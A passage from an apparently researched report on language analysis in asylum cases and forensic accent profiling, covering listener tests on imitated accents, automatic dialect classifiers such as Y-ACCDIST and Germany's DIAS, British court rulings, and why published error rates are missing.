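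Markham reported in 1999 that listeners varied widely in their ability to detect an imitated accent, and Goodman and colleagues reported in 2024 that some cultural groups are better at it than others. An average over all listeners can therefore understate the ability of a well-chosen local and overstate that of a stranger to the accent.

In 2026 two linguists at Lancaster University tested 35 native speakers of British English online. The listeners heard 18 clips of three trained actors, all women, speaking lines from a mock scam call. Each actor spoke twice in her own accent and twice in the accent of each of the other two, so 6 clips were natural and 12 were imitated. The listeners first sorted the clips by speaker, knowing only that the speakers might be disguising their voices. They then learned that the disguise was an accent and labelled each clip natural or imitated.

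A simple percentage would be misleading here. A suspicious listener who called every clip imitated would get 12 of the 18 right without hearing any difference. The linguists therefore used a measure called sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), which separates the ability to hear a difference from a general leaning towards one answer. It compares two proportions:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of natural accents that a listener calls natural, and F is the share of imitated accents that the same listener calls natural. The function z converts each share to a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean. If the listener calls natural and imitated accents natural equally often, the two positions are the same, so d′, the difference between them, is 0. A listener who doesn't favor either answer would be right about 69% of the time with a d′ of 1 and about 84% of the time with a d′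 of 2.

The 35 listeners' sensitivity averaged 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.20. The interval includes zero, so the experiment gives no good evidence that they could tell imitated accents from natural ones. Even at the interval's upper end, an unbiased listener would be right only about 54% of the time. The listeners also leaned towards calling accents imitated, probably in part because they knew by then that the speakers had been disguising themselves. The averages for sensitivity and bias imply that they called about 60% of the imitated accents imitated, and about 57% of the natural ones. If an official relied on such a listener, a verdict of "imitated" would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.60 / 0.57, or 1.05, which would barely change the odds that the accent was imitated.

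The actors also confused the listeners about who was speaking. All but one listener thought there were more than three speakers, and the average guess was more than six. When the women imitated accents, listeners were worse at both grouping one woman's clips together and telling different women apart. This matters for ear-witnesses, who may hear a disguised voice once and later have to recognise the speaker.

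The experiment gives reason to doubt ordinary listeners' judgments of short recordings, but it is weaker evidence about LADO. Three trained actors cannot represent everyone who might fake an accent, and most asylum applicants have had no such training. The confidence interval reflects differences among the 35 listeners, not how much the result might change with other actors. Each clip was also a single utterance, whereas an imitator in a 20- or 30-minute interview has to keep up the accent while telling stories and choosing words, and has many more chances to say *mu* where a Syrian would say *ma*. A trained analyst from the right community would probably notice more than the Lancaster listeners did, but none of these experiments tested that. The clips are much closer to the threatening voicemails police receive, in which a caller has to sustain the accent for only a few sentences.

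### The missing error rate

For her 2016 thesis, Wilson designed a study to test the agencies' own working methods and proposed it to five of them. The Dutch service supplied recordings, but the study did not go ahead because too few agencies would cooperate.

Wilson estimates that Britain alone requested about 1,750 language analyses a year between 2001 and 2011, and the Swedish company Sprakab reportedly produced 40,000 reports in its first ten years. Foulkes and colleagues report that Sprakab says it continuously tests its analysts blind, with independent outside checks. This may well be true, but a court needs the results, broken down by language and type of error, before it can decide how much weight to give a report.

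Nobody appears to have published an error rate for LADO analysts following their usual procedure on a large set of recordings from speakers of known origin. By the time Gombe reviewed the literature in 2021, the *International Journal of Speech, Language and the Law*, which had published much of the argument over analysts' qualifications, had stopped considering LADO papers without empirical backing.

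Such a test would have to be much larger than the existing ones. To be reasonably confident that its analysts wrongly reject fewer than 1% of genuine applicants, an agency would need them to judge about 300 recordings of genuine speakers without a mistake. To measure how often they wrongly accept false claimants, it would need a similar number of those, including some who had practised the accent. Because an analyst who is good at one language may do no better than chance at another, the agency would have to repeat the test for each language it handles.

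## Tests of automatic dialect recognition

Testing software is much faster than testing human analysts, because a program can label thousands of recordings in a few hours. Researchers regularly publish the results, so software has published error rates, which human analysts lack. But most of those rates come from recordings much like the ones the developers used to build the software, and an asylum interview or a voicemail may sound quite different. Germany's asylum office already uses dialect software, and a European Union project, which the Dutch immigration service (IND) describes in *CELIA*, is developing new language assessment methods for asylum offices across Europe.

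### Classifiers that learn from labelled audio

Most current systems are neural classifiers. Developers label many hours of recorded speech by dialect and train a neural network to match the labels as often as possible, without specifying which sounds matter. Given a new recording, the network scores every dialect on its list and returns the one with the highest score.

In a typical example from *NADI 2026*, Sullivan, Talafha and colleagues (2026) took a network that could already tell 107 languages apart and trained it further on ten hours of speech per Arabic dialect. They first adjusted only the last layer, which produces the answer, and then the whole network.

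A network trained this way can exploit anything in the audio that goes along with the labels. If most of the Egyptian recordings came from a television studio and most of the Moroccan ones from telephones, it could score well just by recognising telephone audio. This may have happened in a 2010 study by Biadsy and colleagues, who sorted speakers into five broad groups of Arabic dialects. Their equal error rate was only 6%, meaning that when the system was set to wrongly accept and wrongly reject speakers equally often, it did each 6% of the time. Two years later, Boril and colleagues pointed out that differences between the recording channels might have helped to separate the groups.

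### How Y-ACCDIST works

Y-ACCDIST, the York accent recognition system, builds on a method that Huckvale published in 2004. Its developers designed it to use only the pronunciation of vowels and consonants. In *Computational modelling of segmental and prosodic levels of analysis*, Brown and Hellmuth (2022) applied it to eight Arabic dialects.

The system needs a transcript as well as a recording. A program called a forced aligner matches the two and estimates when each vowel and consonant occurs. Brown and Hellmuth transcribed every dialect using the sounds of Standard Arabic. The word for "heart" begins with a hard g in some dialects and a glottal stop (a catch in the throat) in others, but the transcripts always use *qalb*. The label q therefore covers whichever sound the speaker made, and the differences between dialects appear in the acoustic measurements.

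At the midpoint of each sound, the system takes 12 numbers that summarise the balance of high and low frequencies. It then averages each number over all the speaker's examples of that sound, so each speaker has one set of 12 for q, one for s, one for a, and so on.

Next, the system calculates how far apart each pair of sounds is. If the averages for two sounds are a₁ to a₁₂ and b₁ to b₁₂, the distance between them is

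d = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₁₂ − b₁₂)²)

An inventory of 30 sounds would give 435 pairwise distances, which together form the system's model of the speaker's accent. The distance between q and the glottal stop is small for Egyptians, who typically pronounce q as a glottal stop, and larger for Moroccans, who more often keep the two sounds apart. In English, the vowels of "foot" and "strut" are close together for most people from the north of England and further apart for people from the south.

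Measuring distances between sounds within one person's speech also removes much of the variation unrelated to accent. A man and a woman from Leeds have different voices, but the vowels in "foot" and "strut" should be about equally close for both.

Finally, a support vector machine, a standard method for sorting data into classes, compares the speaker with reference groups. It treats each speaker's distances as a point in a space with one dimension per distance. It finds the boundary that best separates the Egyptian speakers from everyone else, then does the same for the Moroccans and each of the other groups. The system assigns a new speaker the dialect whose boundary places the speaker's point most clearly on that dialect's side.

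### Why its developers call it explainable

Neural classifiers also turn a recording into a long list of numbers, but those numbers mix accent with everything else in the audio, and it is hard to tell which linguistic features they represent. In Y-ACCDIST, each number is the distance between two named sounds. Brown, Franco-Pedroso and González-Rodríguez (2022) argue in *A segmentally-informed solution to automatic accent classification* that this difference matters in court. They cite the 2015 English case of Slade, in which the court did not admit evidence from speaker recognition software, partly because it doubted that anyone could explain the method to a jury.

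One mistake shows what an explanation might look like. The system had labelled a native speaker of English as a native speaker of Mandarin. When the researchers plotted this person's distances against the average for native English speakers, the pairs that stood out repeatedly involved "ch" and "sh". They suggest three possible reasons. The speaker may have made these sounds with the tongue further back, as Mandarin speakers may do. The telephone line may have caused the pattern by cutting off the high frequencies that characterise both sounds, although other speakers' plots did not show it. Or the speaker may have said too few of these sounds to give a stable average.

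A barrister could question an expert about any of these, which would be hard to do with the output of a neural network. But Brown and colleagues could not tell which of the three was right, so a phonetician still has to listen, using the explanation as a guide to where to look. Some of the distances are also hard to interpret. The distance between the vowels of "foot" and "strut" means much more to a linguist than the distance between "ch" and a vowel.

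The developers achieve this clarity partly by leaving out some features of speech. Y-ACCDIST's standard version ignores melody and voice quality, and it misses differences in timing because it measures only the midpoint of each sound. It also ignores grammar and word choice, so putting *mu* before a verb would not count against an imitator.

### Y-ACCDIST on Arabic and on telephone English

Brown and Hellmuth tested the system on 86 people, classifying each one after training on the others. The system labelled 95.3% of the speakers correctly when they read a dialogue and a story aloud, about two and a half minutes each, and 77.9% (67 of 86) when they talked freely. Guessing would label 12.5% correctly.

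The result on free speech matters more for asylum work. In that test, the system labelled all 24 Moroccans and Tunisians correctly, but only 43 of the 62 speakers (about 69%) from Egypt, Jordan, Syria, Iraq, Kuwait and Oman. The dialects of these six countries are closer to one another, and LADO analysts often have to tell several of them apart.

On read speech, the system did worst on the Syrians, labelling three of the six as Jordanian. Because of the war, Brown and Hellmuth had recorded them in Jordan, where they were living. The three may have picked up Jordanian features, or the two dialects may be too similar for the system to separate reliably. Six people are too few to tell which. The system labelled every Jordanian correctly, so on these figures the label "Jordanian" was only twice as probable for a Jordanian as for a Syrian living in Jordan. A likelihood ratio of 2 is weak evidence,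 even from a system that is right 95% of the time overall.

Brown and Hellmuth also estimated which sounds contributed most, though they warn that the method gives only a rough indication. The sound q ranked highest, and the sound that Syrians pronounce as j ranked fairly high. Arabic speakers are well aware that both vary by place. Other highly ranked sounds, such as s, "sh" and the vowels a and u, vary in ways that linguists have studied little and speakers may not notice. These sounds might help expose an imitator, but everyone in the test spoke in their own accent, so the test cannot show whether the system would detect an imitated one.

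When Brown and Hellmuth used the melody of the read sentences instead of the vowels and consonants, accuracy was 52.1%. The system recognised 11 of 12 Tunisians but only 2 of 12 Syrians.

Brown, Franco-Pedroso and González-Rodríguez used recordings more like those in police work: 700 telephone conversations in English, 100 from each of seven first-language groups. They replaced the hand-made transcripts with the output of speech recognition software, which got 23% of words wrong for native speakers and 36% for the others. Y-ACCDIST identified the first language of 62.6% of the speakers, while guessing would identify 14.3%. Including "er" and "erm" as separate sounds raised the score by about two points. Speakers produce these sounds largely without thinking, which might make them hard to disguise.

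A score of 62.6% is respectable for such poor transcripts, since people often do badly on comparable tasks. In a 2004 experiment cited by Brown and colleagues, 23 listeners sorted North Americans into six dialect groups and were right 30% of the time. But the score would still be a weak basis for a decision about one person.

The same system can also test a single claim, such as "this person's first language is Russian", and give a likelihood ratio instead of a label. This suits LADO better, because the official usually has a claim to verify and the speaker may come from somewhere not on the software's list. The equal error rate was 19.0%, which means that at the matching threshold the system accepts 81% of true claims and 19% of false ones. An acceptance therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.81 / 0.19, or about 4. If the official started with odds of 1 to 4, as in the earlier asylum example,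 an acceptance would make the claim about as likely to be true as false.

### New kinds of recording

Researchers usually test a system on recordings held back from the collection they used to train it. The speakers may be new to the system, but the microphones, topics and style of speech are the same as in training. An out-of-domain test uses recordings of a different kind, so it gives a better idea of how the system will perform when other people use it.

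NADI, a series of competitions on Arabic dialects, included a dialect recognition test in 2026, alongside other tasks such as speech synthesis. The organisers collected new recordings from six countries, covering 18 city dialects. They told entrants only that the countries would come from a list of 20, because systems in earlier tests could take advantage of knowing which answers were possible.

The organisers' baseline system, the network described above, was right 81.19% of the time on the familiar kind of recording but 28.70% of the time on the new ones. All twelve teams on the final leaderboard did better than 28.70%, but only five were right more than half the time. The best, from the Saudi company Thakaa, reached 56.15%.

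Thakaa trained its system on 265 hours of speech from eight collections, which presumably made it less dependent on the quirks of any one collection. The system combined the sound of each recording with an automatic transcript, giving the transcript a weight of about 30%. Three of the top five systems used text, so words and grammar, which Y-ACCDIST leaves out, seem to help. AI Elites, which placed fourth, trained several versions of its model and kept the one that did best on recordings from outside its training collection.

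The fall from 81% to 29% probably has more than one cause. Sullivan and colleagues stress that these systems adapt too closely to their training recordings. But the new test also had a different mix of countries and cities, and the entrants had less information than usual. The organisers say the task "may be too difficult", and suggest telling entrants next time which dialects to expect and reporting results separately for several kinds of recording. An official who knows which country an applicant claims to come from, and which neighbouring countries are plausible alternatives, would have an easier task.

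### What the drop means for asylum recordings

Asylum recordings are likely to differ from the training data. Developers often train on broadcasts, online videos or volunteers reading aloud, whereas an applicant may be nervous and speaking over a video link to a stranger with a different dialect. Applicants may also shift towards Standard Arabic, as Matras described, or have spent years in another country. An asylum office therefore can't assume that software advertised as 80% or 90% accurate will be nearly that accurate on its own recordings.

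An office might treat any label other than the claimed country as a reason for doubt. If NADI's average figures held for its applicants, it would then doubt 44 of every 100 truthful applicants with the best system and 71 with the baseline. The office could reduce the harm by counting a mismatch only when the software gave the claimed country a very low score, but it would have to set that threshold using recordings from its own interviews.

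A match can also be weak evidence of a speaker's origin, as the "Jordanian" label was in Brown and Hellmuth's test. Overall accuracy does not show this, because a Syrian labelled Jordanian and a Syrian labelled Moroccan count equally as errors.

Asylum offices are better placed than most users to solve the problem, because they decide how to record their interviews and repeatedly deal with the same languages. They could record people of known origin over the video link used for interviews and publish the error rates for each pair of neighbouring dialects. They could not safely borrow error rates from elsewhere. Sullivan, Elmadany and colleagues (2026) found in *Arab Voices* that collections of Arabic speech differ widely in subject matter, recording conditions and how their makers label dialects. Brown and Hellmuth add that the makers of one large collection often labelled dialects by the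 country of the YouTube channel, so some of the labels are wrong.

Y-ACCDIST might work better than neural systems with a small, carefully checked collection, because it learned eight dialects from fewer than a hundred people, while neural systems need far more. But Brown and Hellmuth used the same equipment for every speaker, so their 77.9% is not an out-of-domain result and is not directly comparable with NADI's 56.15%.

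### One sentence in ten German dialects

At IAFPA's 2026 conference, Vatho Chem and Reinhold Greisbach presented a test closer to the situation of police with a short recording. It covered 1,193 people from 647 villages and towns in the west of Germany, nearly all of whom sounded over 60. Each person saw the same Standard German sentence, about dry leaves flying through the air in winter, and translated it on the spot into the local dialect.

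Their method first uses a neural network trained on Standard German to turn the recording into phonetic symbols. The network transcribes dialect words roughly as they would sound to a speaker of Standard German. The researchers added some spaces between words by hand but changed none of the symbols. A set of rules then looks for 12 markers, which the researchers based on dialect maps from 1889 to 1923. For instance, a form like *fleicht* for "fly" points to Westphalia, and *drüsch* for "dry" to the Rhineland. Anyone can check which markers the program found and look them up on the maps, which makes this method even easier to explain than Y-ACCDIST.

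The program found no marker for 18.2% of the speakers and gave no result for them. For the other 976, its first guess among ten dialect groups was right 47.5% of the time, and its top three guesses included the right group 86.0% of the time. Across all speakers, those figures fall to about 39% and 70%. Random guessing would give 10% and 30%.

Chem and Greisbach say this result, from a single sentence, is enough to tell the Low German dialects in the north of the region from the Central German ones further south, which might help police narrow a search. The conditions were favourable, though, because the speakers were deliberately using their dialect. An anonymous caller might speak something close to Standard German, and would probably not use the words on the list.

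Some of the 18.2% may also have been speaking near-standard German, but Chem and Greisbach attribute most of these failures to bad transcription. The network had learned from Standard German and had to handle background noise, elderly voices, hesitations and unfamiliar words, so the transcription step was in effect an out-of-domain test. A program that gives no answer in such cases is at least safer than one that always picks a dialect.

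Chem and Greisbach conclude that their method is not yet suitable for forensic use. They expect better speech recognition to improve it considerably. They also think that with manual transcription it could already place speakers reliably, and in some regions more precisely. A trained person would then do the listening, and the software would only look up the results.

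## What asylum systems and courts have recorded

Governments have analysed asylum applicants' speech since the early 1990s. Their rules, contracts and court cases show who makes the recordings, how much time and money the analysts get, and what happens when an applicant challenges a report.

### The British procedure

The current version of the Home Office's language analysis guidance, version 29, was published on 21 August 2026 and changed only the booking form. An officer must have a specific reason to doubt an applicant's claimed origin before requesting an analysis. For example, the applicant may speak the expected language badly, give contradictory accounts, produce unreliable documents or fail to name landmarks near home. Strong signs that the accent or dialect is wrong for the claimed place also count, although an officer who doesn't speak the language would presumably have to learn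 of them from the interpreter.

A senior Home Office caseworker must approve each test, and the applicant must be at least 12. Officers must not order a test if they already have enough evidence to accept the claimed origin, and they don't normally need one if other evidence, such as a fingerprint match, clearly points to another country. Tests cost money, so the Home Office reserves them for cases where they would help most.

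An official reading the result should take into account that the analyst hears only people whom an officer already doubts. Even before the analysis, their claimed origins are less likely to be true than those of applicants in general. If the officer's doubt came from the applicant's accent, and the analyst then reports that the accent doesn't fit the claimed origin, the two findings largely repeat each other, and the official should not count them as separate evidence.

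Since October 2025 the Home Office has not needed an applicant's consent for language analysis. It cannot legally force an applicant to take part, but officials may treat an unexplained refusal as an attempt to conceal information, which can damage the applicant's credibility.

The officer books the interview with The Big Word, a company in Leeds, and tells it the claimed linguistic origin and anything that might affect the applicant's speech, but not the applicant's name. The officer then makes the Teams call, introduces the applicant by a reference number, and may watch the interview but not take part. Because the company makes the recording, the applicant never handles the file.

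About half an hour after the interview, the company sends a preliminary finding that the speech is consistent with the claimed origin, inconsistent with it, or neither. Officials are not allowed to mention this finding in their decision, but they can ask the applicant about it, who may still be waiting in the interview booth. The applicant then has an early chance to mention a parent from elsewhere or two years spent in Egypt, though a dishonest applicant could invent such an explanation.

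The full report follows within three working days if the analyst accepts the claimed origin, and within five if not. Applicants can ask for the recording, and the Home Office must send the full report with any refusal that refers to it. A word-for-word translation costs extra, so a lawyer who wants one has to explain why. The translation would not record the details of accent that the two sides usually dispute.

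Officials weigh a language analyst's conclusion and reasoning against the interview, the documents and what the applicant knows about the claimed country. If the analyst's report strongly supports the claimed nationality and the applicant has a well-founded fear of persecution there, the Home Office must grant protection.

Home Office spending suggests that analysts still have little time for each case. The *Contract for the provision of Language Analysis Services* (2024) is worth £1,151,342 over three years, and price made up 35% of the score when officials compared the three bids. The Home Office paid a similar amount, about £1.2 million, for 4,760 reports between 2014 and 2017. If the number of reports has stayed similar, the price per report is still far from the doubling that Hoskin, Cambier-Langeveld and Foulkes called for in 2020.

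### The Supreme Court and the certainty of experts

For years British officials relied on the company Sprakab, which also worked for Sweden, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands. In 2010 the Upper Tribunal, which hears asylum appeals, examined Sprakab's methods in the case of RB and issued general guidance. The tribunal said that if an analyst gave a clear and reasoned opinion "in terms of certainty or near certainty", a judge would need little more to decide whether an applicant's history was true.

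The tribunal had heard mostly from Sprakab, whose manager and three other staff gave evidence. The applicant's expert died shortly before the hearing. The linguist Nurse had written a critique based on some 50 Sprakab reports, but it reached the tribunal only after the hearing. The judges declined to treat it as expert evidence because nobody had cross-examined him.

The guidance soon affected two other applicants, MN and KY, who both said they belonged to a minority clan from Mogadishu. Sprakab's analysts had listened to KY on the telephone for 18 minutes and concluded that her Somali came "with certainty" from Kenya, not Somalia. One analyst had been born in Mogadishu but had last been there in 1990, about 18 years earlier. The company's summary of this analyst's expertise listed Somali and two of its dialects, but not Reer Hamar, the dialect KY said she spoke. The analysts also wrote that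 KY's knowledge of her home area sounded rehearsed. The tribunal judge who heard both appeals treated the RB guidance as leaving almost nothing to argue about.

The case reached the UK Supreme Court as *Secretary of State for Home Department v MN and KY* (2014), where five judges unanimously ruled against the government. Lord Carnwath, who wrote the judgment, found that the analysts had shown no expertise in local geography or culture, and that the remark about rehearsal was for an advocate to make, not an expert. He also criticised the guidance, writing that tribunals had to examine the reasoning behind a report for themselves, however confident its conclusion. Because nothing else supported the refusal of KY's claim, she won her appeal, while MN's case went back to the Upper Tribunal.

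The ruling also requires the government to show that its experts are qualified. It is not enough to give the applicant the tape and leave them to find a rival expert. Lord Carnwath suggested that analysts should explain how they know where people use a particular dialect or form, and that the company might have to disclose cases in which a court had rejected an analyst's conclusions.

The judges accepted Sprakab's method in principle and did not find its analyses unreliable. They also accepted that its staff could sometimes remain anonymous, because applicants had threatened some of them. The ruling sets out how judges should treat a language report, but it is not evidence of how often such reports are right.

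Around the same time, the Home Office made Verified its main supplier and kept Sprakab as a reserve. In *Failed by Words*, the Institute of Race Relations thinks this was probably because of cost, but that the judgment had some influence on the August 2014 instructions, which emphasised the rule against relying on language analysis alone.

### Fifty reports on Syrians

Matras examined 50 of Verified's reports on people who said they were Syrian, along with the recordings, all of which he obtained from the applicants' lawyers. Half the reports concerned Arabic and half Kurmanji, and all dated from 2015 to 2017. In every case Verified's analysts had rejected the claimed origin, the Home Office had refused asylum, and the applicant had appealed with a counter-expert report.

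Fourteen people had signed the 50 reports as linguists, and two of them had written 23. Only one of the fourteen had specialised in phonetics, and none knew any Arabic or Kurdish. They depended on native-speaker analysts who had no degree in linguistics. A single Syrian analyst often assessed both Arabic and Kurmanji for applicants from all over the country. Fraser worried about this kind of arrangement between analyst and supervisor.

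The analysts also did not explain in their reports how they reached their conclusions from the examples. One applicant said he came from Qamishli, in north-eastern Syria. The analysts listed 45 examples from his speech and marked 24 as consistent with that origin, but concluded that his speech was "most likely inconsistent" with it. They could still be right, because some forms reveal far more than others, but they did not say which examples had decided the matter.

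Some of the analysts' interpretations were weak. An applicant from Raqqa sometimes pronounced q as a glottal stop, which the analysts took as a sign that he was from Cairo, although people in cities across Syria and its neighbours do the same. He also used the Syrian j sound, which people in Cairo do not use. The analysts attributed this to the Nile Delta, which let them keep their hypothesis that he was Egyptian. The tribunal allowed his appeal, partly because the team had no evident qualifications in Arabic.

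In another case, a young man said he had left Aleppo for Egypt at 13, and his speech mixed Syrian and Egyptian forms. The first judge accepted Verified's report. The Upper Tribunal reversed the decision because the report's authors had ignored his years in Egypt and had not explained the Syrian features they had heard.

Matras learned the results of nine of the fifty appeals, and the applicants had won eight. Among Syrians who applied between 2011 and 2015, his figures show 173 successful appeals and 238 unsuccessful ones, a success rate of 42%. Matras had only cases in which Verified had rejected the claim and a lawyer had thought it worth hiring an expert, so his results do not show that Verified was wrong eight times out of nine. A judge may also allow an appeal because the official report is badly argued, even if its conclusion is true.

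Matras works as a counter-expert, so he is not a neutral observer. His website quotes judges who preferred his evidence, including one in *Extracts from Tribunal Decisions* who describes his report as more than fatal to Verified's. The extracts show that some judges found the official reports unconvincing, but because Matras chose them, they cannot show how often that happens.

### When two experts disagree

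Dutch courts have sometimes been just as critical of counter-experts. In July 2018 a court in The Hague dismissed the findings of a counter-expert who had started from the applicants' account and checked whether their speech fitted it. The court reasoned that speech that fits an account may have other explanations. Hoskin and colleagues cite the ruling in their reply to Matras.

They also describe how one counter-expert worded conclusions over several years. Some were as strong as "without a doubt", and some named a particular village. There was no fixed scale, so a judge could not tell whether "I believe" was stronger or weaker than "very confident". Counter-experts have a reason to use strong words. Verrips, who ran a Dutch company that arranged counter-reports, wrote in 2010 that the immigration service would not change its mind unless the second expert confirmed the claimed origin with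 a high degree of certainty.

Verrips also estimated that official analysts and counter-experts agreed in only 30% to 60% of cases. According to Hoskin and colleagues, these disagreements are about whether the speech supports the claim at all. By contrast, two experts who compare voices in a criminal case very rarely reach opposite conclusions.

This disagreement gives a rough minimum for the error rate, even though nobody knows where the applicants came from. If two experts give opposite answers about whether a person comes from Syria, one of them must be wrong. A disagreement rate of 40% means that at least 20% of all the opinions compared were wrong, and a rate of 70% means at least 35%. The true share could be higher, because two experts who agree can both be wrong. If some experts answered that they could not tell, the minimum would be lower.

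These percentages apply only to disputed cases, which are probably harder than average, and they don't show which side made more mistakes. The counter-experts did badly in the eight Dutch cases where the truth later came out, but those cases are a poor sample for the reasons given earlier.

Hoskin and colleagues say much of the disagreement arises because the two sides answer different questions, with some counter-experts asking only whether the applicant's story could be true. They add that an answer to that question should rarely change the outcome, because the applicant has to prove the claim. This doesn't conflict with the Supreme Court's ruling, since an applicant can have to prove where he comes from while the government still has to prove that the expert it uses against him knows the language.

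### Germany's dialect software

Since 2017, Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) has used software called DIAS, a German abbreviation for "dialect identification assistance system", to recognise applicants' dialects. The German federal government described it as speech-biometrics software adapted to the office's needs in its first answer to parliament on the subject, *Einsatz von Akzenterkennungssoftware durch das Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*. Juliane Beck writes in *Where Are You Really From?* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that Germany is still the only country actively using such a tool.

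BAMF uses DIAS on applicants over 14 who have no identity papers or whose papers look forged, usually on the day they file their claim. Staff dial an internal number, and the applicant describes a picture over the telephone in their mother tongue for two or three minutes. As in Britain, the authorities control the recording.

The software compares the recording with statistical models of five groups of Arabic dialects (Maghrebi, Egyptian, Levantine, Iraqi and Gulf) and of Dari and Farsi, the Persian varieties of Afghanistan and Iran. It reports anything else as another language or dialect. BAMF also used it for Pashto until April 2023. The software uses a numerical summary of how the recording sounds, the frequency of speech sounds, and grammar.

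The result is a list of percentages, such as Beck's example of 85% Gulf, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi. Under BAMF's internal instruction *Sprachbiometrie*, staff put the result in the applicant's file, and the interviewer must raise any contradiction and let the applicant explain it.

These percentages leave out the rest of an applicant's file, so they cannot be the probability that her claim is true. If the applicant in Beck's example says she is Syrian, the interviewer can easily misread her score as a 10% chance that she is telling the truth.

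The groups are also broad. The Levantine group covers Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and the Palestinian territories, so even software that always chose the right group could not tell a Syrian from a Jordanian.

### How often DIAS is wrong

The German government's *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, a November 2023 answer to parliament, gives a recognition rate for Arabic dialects of about 80% in 2017 and about 87% after further training in 2023. Beck reports that BAMF now claims up to 85%. These are overall figures, and an asylum office needs them broken down by dialect. Entrants at NADI 2026 did much worse on unfamiliar recordings, but they had to choose among more dialects.

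Members of parliament also asked how many individual results had been wrong. The government replied that there was no error rate in that sense, because the software gives only an indication of origin, which the interviewer then considers. But an indication can still be wrong, and the office needs to know how often to decide how much weight to give it.

According to the same answer, BAMF ran the software 29,632 times in 2022 and 22,947 times in the first half of 2023. The results supported the applicant's account in 78% of cases in 2022 and 81% in early 2023, and did not support it in the rest. The government warns that staff entered these figures by hand.

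Suppose the software labels 87% of truthful applicants correctly and contradicts every false claim. For 19% of all results to contradict the applicant, about 7% of applicants would have to be lying. Out of 1,000 people, the software would then contradict all 70 who lied and 13% of the 930 who told the truth, which is about 121 people. Nearly two thirds of the people it contradicted would therefore be telling the truth. If the software were right only 81% of the time on real telephone recordings, its mistakes would be enough to explain every contradiction, even if no applicant had lied.

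The calculation is rough because the 87% comes from tests on Arabic while the totals include Dari and Farsi, and because the software would miss a Jordanian who claimed to be Syrian. But whatever the exact numbers, even fairly accurate software will contradict many honest people when most applicants are honest.

The interview is supposed to correct such mistakes, and a good interviewer probably corrects many. If serious doubts about nationality remain, BAMF can order an analysis by a human expert, but the government describes this as exceptional and does not count how often it happens. Recording how often these experts disagreed with the software would have been an easy way to check the software's accuracy.

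Beck argues that the software is least suited to the people BAMF uses it on. People from border regions, speakers of minority dialects and people who have lived in several countries are more likely both to sound ambiguous and to need a test. Beck reports that BAMF does not specifically train its staff to avoid relying too much on the results. BAMF last checked the software's training data properly in 2023 and has bought no new data from outside. Applicants can dispute a result in their interview, but they cannot find out how the software reached it. As of June 2026, no court case about the software was pending.

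Outsiders have had little success getting an independent assessment. Ozkul (2022), in *BAMF's use of Language and Dialect Identification*, asked BAMF for the current error rate and for an evaluation that the office had expected to finish in the second quarter of 2018. The technical university in Nuremberg carried out a scientific evaluation in 2024, but by June 2026 BAMF had not published the results or set a date for doing so. Mrkaja (2025), in *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF*, describes the office's digital tools overall as expensive, error-prone and seldom helpful.

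### CELIA and the AI Act

Asylum offices in other European countries may soon have two services for analysing a speaker's origin. The Dutch immigration service describes a project called CELIA, running from 2024 to 2027, that plans to offer a quick indication of origin, which may use AI, and a full analysis by experts.

This could improve on the German system if every unfavourable quick result led to a full analysis by experts who did not know the software's result. The experts could then correct the software's mistakes about honest applicants, but they would never see the false claimants it had accepted. Experts who knew the software's result might just agree with it, and the two matching opinions would look like stronger evidence than they were.

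The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will regulate such software. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they help authorities examine asylum applications, including assessing the reliability of evidence. Developers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, use suitable and representative data, keep technical documentation, and tell users how accurate the systems are. The systems must keep logs and allow a person to oversee and overrule them.

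The asylum office must also assign trained people to oversee the system, assess its effects on fundamental rights before using it, and tell applicants that it uses the system. An applicant who receives a harmful decision based on the system's output can ask for an explanation of the system's role.

The Act makes an exception for systems that only do preparatory work and pose no significant risk. This exception probably would not cover dialect software, even if an office argued that the result is just one hint among many. The exception excludes software that profiles individuals, meaning software that automatically evaluates personal characteristics such as behaviour or movements.

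These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as asylum, the National Law Review reported that month. The deadline for DIAS may be later, because the Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older systems into line, unless their design was significantly changed before then.

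The Act would not necessarily make the missing error rates public. The developer has to state the system's accuracy to the asylum office but not to applicants, and asylum systems are listed in a part of the EU's register that the public cannot see. The Act also does not apply to an analyst who listens without software.

### Why the totals do not show accuracy

Cambier-Langeveld defends language analysis partly on the grounds that it often helps applicants without identity documents. A refugee who has lost his passport may have no better evidence of where he grew up than his speech, and a favourable report can remove a doubt that would otherwise count against him. The available figures fit this claim. Sprakab's manager thought the company supported applicants in about 60% of its cases, and DIAS supports them even more often.

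A high share of favourable results does not show that the results are accurate. If 60% of applicants were genuine and the analysts made no mistakes, they would support 60% of claims. They would also support 60% if 90% of applicants were genuine and the analysts wrongly rejected 35% of the genuine claims and accepted 15% of the false ones (0.90 × 0.65 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.60).

Officials' later decisions don't show whether a language report was right either, because an official may have refused the claim on the strength of that report. In February 2025 a member of parliament asked how many people whose claimed origin the British contractor had judged false were still granted protection. The minister's reply, in the Home Office's *Asylum* (2025), gave no figure. A figure would have shown only how often officials disagreed with the analyst.

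It seldom becomes known afterwards whether an asylum decision was correct. A person who wins asylum with a false story has a strong reason to keep to it, and a genuine refugee who is refused may have no way to prove the mistake. The Dutch amnesty was unusual because it gave some people a reason to correct their stories.

Offices could still measure how often they reject true claims about origin, using applicants whose passports officials have verified or who find their papers later. The offices would have to ask where each person grew up, but these applicants would have little reason to lie about it. Offices could also mix these applicants' recordings in with the rest, so that analysts did not know which ones were tests.

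Such recordings should become easier to collect. EU rules that took effect in June 2026 require asylum offices to make audio recordings of their interviews, and BAMF has bought equipment to do this, according to the German government's *IT-Umstellung in Verbindung mit der Umsetzung der GEAS-Reform* (2026). Measuring how often offices accept false claims would be harder, because it would require recordings of people known to be lying about their origin.

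## Accent profiling in criminal investigations

Police ask for an accent profile to decide where to start looking for an unknown speaker. If he probably grew up around Sunderland, for example, they can play the recording on local radio and look first at people with a connection to the city. The accent can't identify him or show whether he committed the crime. In the hunt for the Yorkshire Ripper, police had an accurate profile of a man on a tape but wrongly assumed he was the murderer.

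### Building a profile

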